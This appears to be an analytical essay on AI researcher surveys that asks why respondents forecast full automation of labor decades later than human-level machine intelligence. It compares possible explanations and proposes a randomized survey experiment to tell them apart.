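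Averaging doesn't create the gap, since Adamczewski got very similar 50% dates by taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. But averaging does change how the gap varies with probability. In the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format, FAOL trails HLMI by 35 years at 10% and by 50 years at both 50% and 90%, so the gap grows far less than it does on the average curves. A minority of optimists raises the early part of the average FAOL curve. The median respondent gave FAOL a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years, but about one in seven gave it 30% or more.

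This weakens the case for unpacking. Suppose listing occupations divided the odds of success by the same factor in every year, and that factor were large enough to move the median wait from 20 to 70 years. Extending the curve through the HLMI answers would then give FAOL answers of about 28, 70 and 175 years. A fixed delay of 50 years would give 55, 70 and 100. The actual answers of 40, 70 and 100 are closer to a fixed delay, as if respondents thought of full automation as a further stage after HLMI. They may be adding up time, as people do when they estimate how long a job will take, or they may think occupations involve something that tasks don't. The comparison is rough, since different people answered the two questions and many probably chose 100 years because it is a round number.

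### A task as something small and well specified

Occupations may involve responsibility that individual tasks do not. A task such as translating a document has clear instructions and an end. A translator's job also includes finding out what the client needs, noticing mistakes in the original and deciding what to do about them. If respondents take "every task" to mean every well-specified piece of work, HLMI is an easier milestone than FAOL, and they can give it an earlier date without contradicting themselves.

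AI research provides the best evidence for this reading. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and of replicating one within 12. Yet they expected the occupation of AI researcher to become fully automatable later than HLMI, which they expected in 24 years. They seem to think an AI researcher's job involves much more than producing papers. The task questions set a lower bar because they ignored cost, but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

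The size of the gap is hard to explain this way. Respondents would have to believe that machines could do every specifiable piece of a job better and more cheaply than people, but that the remaining judgment and coordination would take another half-century. Some may believe that. But Grace and colleagues also asked roughly 280 people how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. Someone who gives that answer thinks the delay will probably be less than 30 years, even though "vastly better" is a higher bar than FAOL.

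Combining those answers with the average HLMI curve, and treating the delay as independent of when HLMI arrives, gives a rough estimate of a 50% chance of AI that is vastly better at all professions by the late 2080s. The FAOL group's date for AI that is merely better and cheaper was 2116. Mentioning professions doesn't always produce a date after 2100. Researchers seem to expect a shorter delay when the question ties professions to HLMI.

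### Physical work

People may also picture mental work when they read "task" and include physical work when they read "occupation". AI researchers spend most of their time on software, and robots have often improved more slowly than programs that handle text and images. Someone who reads the two words this way would add time to the occupation forecast for building machines as dexterous as a plumber or a surgeon.

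However, the survey's tasks included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running a 5 km race as a two-legged robot, and respondents expected all three within about ten years. They expected the hardest physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home, in 17 years, which was sooner than they expected publishable mathematical theorems. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated are also evidence against physical work as the explanation, since construction and repair weren't in the top five. Physical work may still explain some of the late date for surgeons.

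### Adoption and disruption

The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody has a job. Respondents could easily have forgotten the instruction to think about feasibility and estimated when companies would replace everyone. Specialists have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that text, but human researchers checked and revised it. Estimating adoption would also produce something like the fixed delay in the median answers, because the technology would have to exist before it could spread.

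A misreading of this kind should also have delayed the dates for individual occupations, since FAOL respondents saw the same instruction when they dated those, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In the fixed-years format, Adamczewski found that the median respondent gave retail salespeople a 50% chance of becoming fully automatable within 20 years and 90% within 50. For all occupations, the figures were 2% and 10%. If these respondents were thinking about adoption, they expected shops to adopt AI fairly quickly. The misreading can explain the gap only if the phrase "full automation of labor" alone caused it, or if people expect adoption to be very slow in a few occupations.

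The retail answers are an even bigger problem for the idea that respondents expected a disaster. Because the FAOL question didn't rule out major disruption, its respondents could reasonably have allowed for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research. Suppose that a disruption prevents FAOL with probability q, and that researchers otherwise expect it exactly when they expect HLMI. Then

P(FAOL by t) = (1 − q) × P(HLMI by t)

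The average answers for 10 years, 6.0% and 18.3%, give a q of 67%. Researchers would have to believe there was a two-thirds chance of a disruption within ten years serious enough to stop AI progress. Someone who gives retail sales a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years can't believe that. A smaller perceived chance of disruption might still add a few years to the FAOL date.

### Examples as samples of the whole

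Few people can think through every task or occupation, so they may treat the examples they have just considered as typical of the rest. Most of the 39 tasks looked easy, and respondents expected all but one of them before HLMI. The four named occupations included surgeon and AI researcher, both of which they expected later than any of the tasks. If so, people will expect AI to do "everything" sooner after considering a few games and translations than after considering surgery. Easy examples should then make forecasts earlier, which support theory doesn't predict.

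The FAOL group's examples were mixed, though. Truck drivers and retail salespeople were easy cases, and someone who took the four jobs as a fair sample would have no reason to give a date much later than the hardest of them. Respondents chose the fifth job for being difficult, so it wasn't a sample. This account therefore explains the early HLMI date better than the late FAOL date.

Analysts could use the public data to test whether the example tasks influence people's overall forecasts. AI Impacts chose each person's four tasks at random, so some people considered unsolved mathematical problems, while others saw only tasks such as folding laundry and playing *Angry Birds*. If the examples do influence the forecast, people with harder tasks should give HLMI a later date. Analysts would have to group people by the tasks they received rather than the dates they gave, since an optimist will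 give early dates for everything.

About half of the HLMI group should have received at least one of the six tasks with dates more than ten years away. In the fixed-years format, roughly 430 people would have received such a task and roughly 430 would not, enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in the chance of HLMI within 20 years. This assumes that everyone in the HLMI group also answered the task questions, and answered them first. HLMI and FAOL differed by 22 points at 20 years, so the test could detect an effect about a quarter as large. AI Impacts has released the anonymized responses and Adamczewski has released his code, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

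If respondents who saw hard tasks gave later dates for HLMI than those who saw easy tasks, that would show that earlier questions can influence the forecasts that follow them, which must also be true for the unpacking hypothesis to hold. It wouldn't show whether the hard tasks had delayed the date or the easy ones had brought it forward. Telling these apart would require a group that saw no tasks.

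### Reluctance and unsettled opinions

Automating every occupation includes automating chief executives, generals and government ministers. Machines that could do those jobs better than people might end up in charge, because a company with a slow human boss could lose business to a company without one. Researchers who think of AI as a tool may resist that conclusion by forecasting a date far in the future. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and one, which is compatible with some respondents rejecting the idea altogether.

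But machines that beat people at every task would be just as good at running companies, so respondents should also have been reluctant to predict HLMI. They were willing to consider frightening outcomes elsewhere in the survey, where they gave AI an average chance of about 16% of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Management came only fourth among the jobs they expected to be automated last, behind computer and mathematical work. If reluctance plays a part, it may have more to do with their own work than with who holds power.

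Researchers may also have no settled forecast for either milestone. One sign of this is that changing the answer format doubled the forecast wait for HLMI. Another is that 196 people in 2023 gave at least one milestone a lower probability of arriving by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible if they understood the question. AI Impacts removed those answers. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, rather than say that experts disagree.

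Instability alone can't explain why FAOL comes later in all four surveys. If people simply guessed, random assignment would make the errors in the two groups similar. Something in the questions must push the guesses in one direction, which would be easier if people's opinions were unsettled.

Adamczewski handles the gap by pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight, which gives a 50% date of 2073. This makes sense if the two questions measure the same opinion with different errors. But if many respondents misread one of the questions, the pooled date partly reflects that misreading.

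### What each explanation predicts

The table lists each account's prediction about the gap between HLMI and FAOL. "Asked both" means the same person gives dates for both milestones, one after the other.

| Explanation | Gap in the two answer formats | Examples considered first | Asked both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | In both, probably larger with fixed years | Hard ones delay the date; easy ones delay it or do nothing | Gap shrinks if people notice the conflict |
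| Adding up time | Larger with fixed probabilities | Hard ones delay the date; easy ones may bring it forward | Gap may remain |
| "Task" read narrowly | In both | Broad, open-ended tasks delay HLMI | Gap remains |
| "Task" read as mental work | In both | Physical tasks delay HLMI | Gap remains |
| FAOL read as adoption | In both, as a delay after HLMI | No effect | Gap remains |
| Disruption | In both | No effect | Gap remains unless both questions have the condition |
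| Examples as samples | In both | Hard ones delay the date; easy ones bring it forward | Gap shrinks, because people have seen both sets |
| Reluctance | In both | Powerful jobs delay the date | HLMI may move later |
| No settled view | Could differ between formats | Any example may have an effect | People make their answers agree |
| **Results so far** | In both: 20 and 70 years; 30% and 2% within 20 years | No published test on HLMI or FAOL | Nobody has asked |

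Nearly all the accounts predict a gap in both answer formats, so comparing the formats does little to distinguish them. Asking the same person for both dates would be more informative. People who understand "task" narrowly, or who are thinking about adoption, have a reason to give different dates and could explain it. People whose dates differ because of the examples they saw have no such reason, but some might keep the gap anyway and invent a justification. Researchers should therefore also ask a separate group to think aloud as they answer.

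### An experiment that separates the wording from the list

In the existing surveys, everyone who dated FAOL had first answered the questions about occupations, so the wording and the list always changed together. An experiment could separate them by assigning researchers at random to four groups:

| | No earlier questions | Five occupations first |
|---|---|---|
| **"Every task"** | A | B |
| **"All occupations"** | C | D |

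Groups A and C would go straight to the final question. Groups B and D would first give dates for five occupations, as the FAOL group does now. All four groups would see the same condition about disruption and give probabilities for the same years, so comparing them wouldn't require a fitted curve.

Each pattern of results would favor a different kind of explanation:

- **C and D give equally late dates, and A and B equally early ones.** The word "occupation" causes the gap and the list does nothing. Unpacking through the earlier questions would be wrong, and the narrow, physical and adoption readings would remain.
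- **A and C agree, while B and D are both later.** The list causes the gap. This is what the unpacking hypothesis predicts, but anchoring on a late date and treating the jobs as samples would produce the same pattern.
- **Only D is late.** The list matters only when the final question is about the same kind of thing. People may not connect surgeons with "every task", even though surgery consists of tasks.
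- **C is later than A, and D is later still.** Both wording and list contribute, and the differences between the groups show how much each adds.
- **All four groups agree.** The cause must be something the experiment made equal or left out, such as the disruption condition or the tasks that many HLMI respondents dated.

In 2023, nearly 2,500 people dated either HLMI or FAOL. If that many people answered in the fixed-years format, each group would have about 620. That would be enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points (calculated) between the two wordings in the list's effect on the chance within 20 years. If the list did make people give later dates, a follow-up that listed only easy jobs could test whether people treat the examples as samples.
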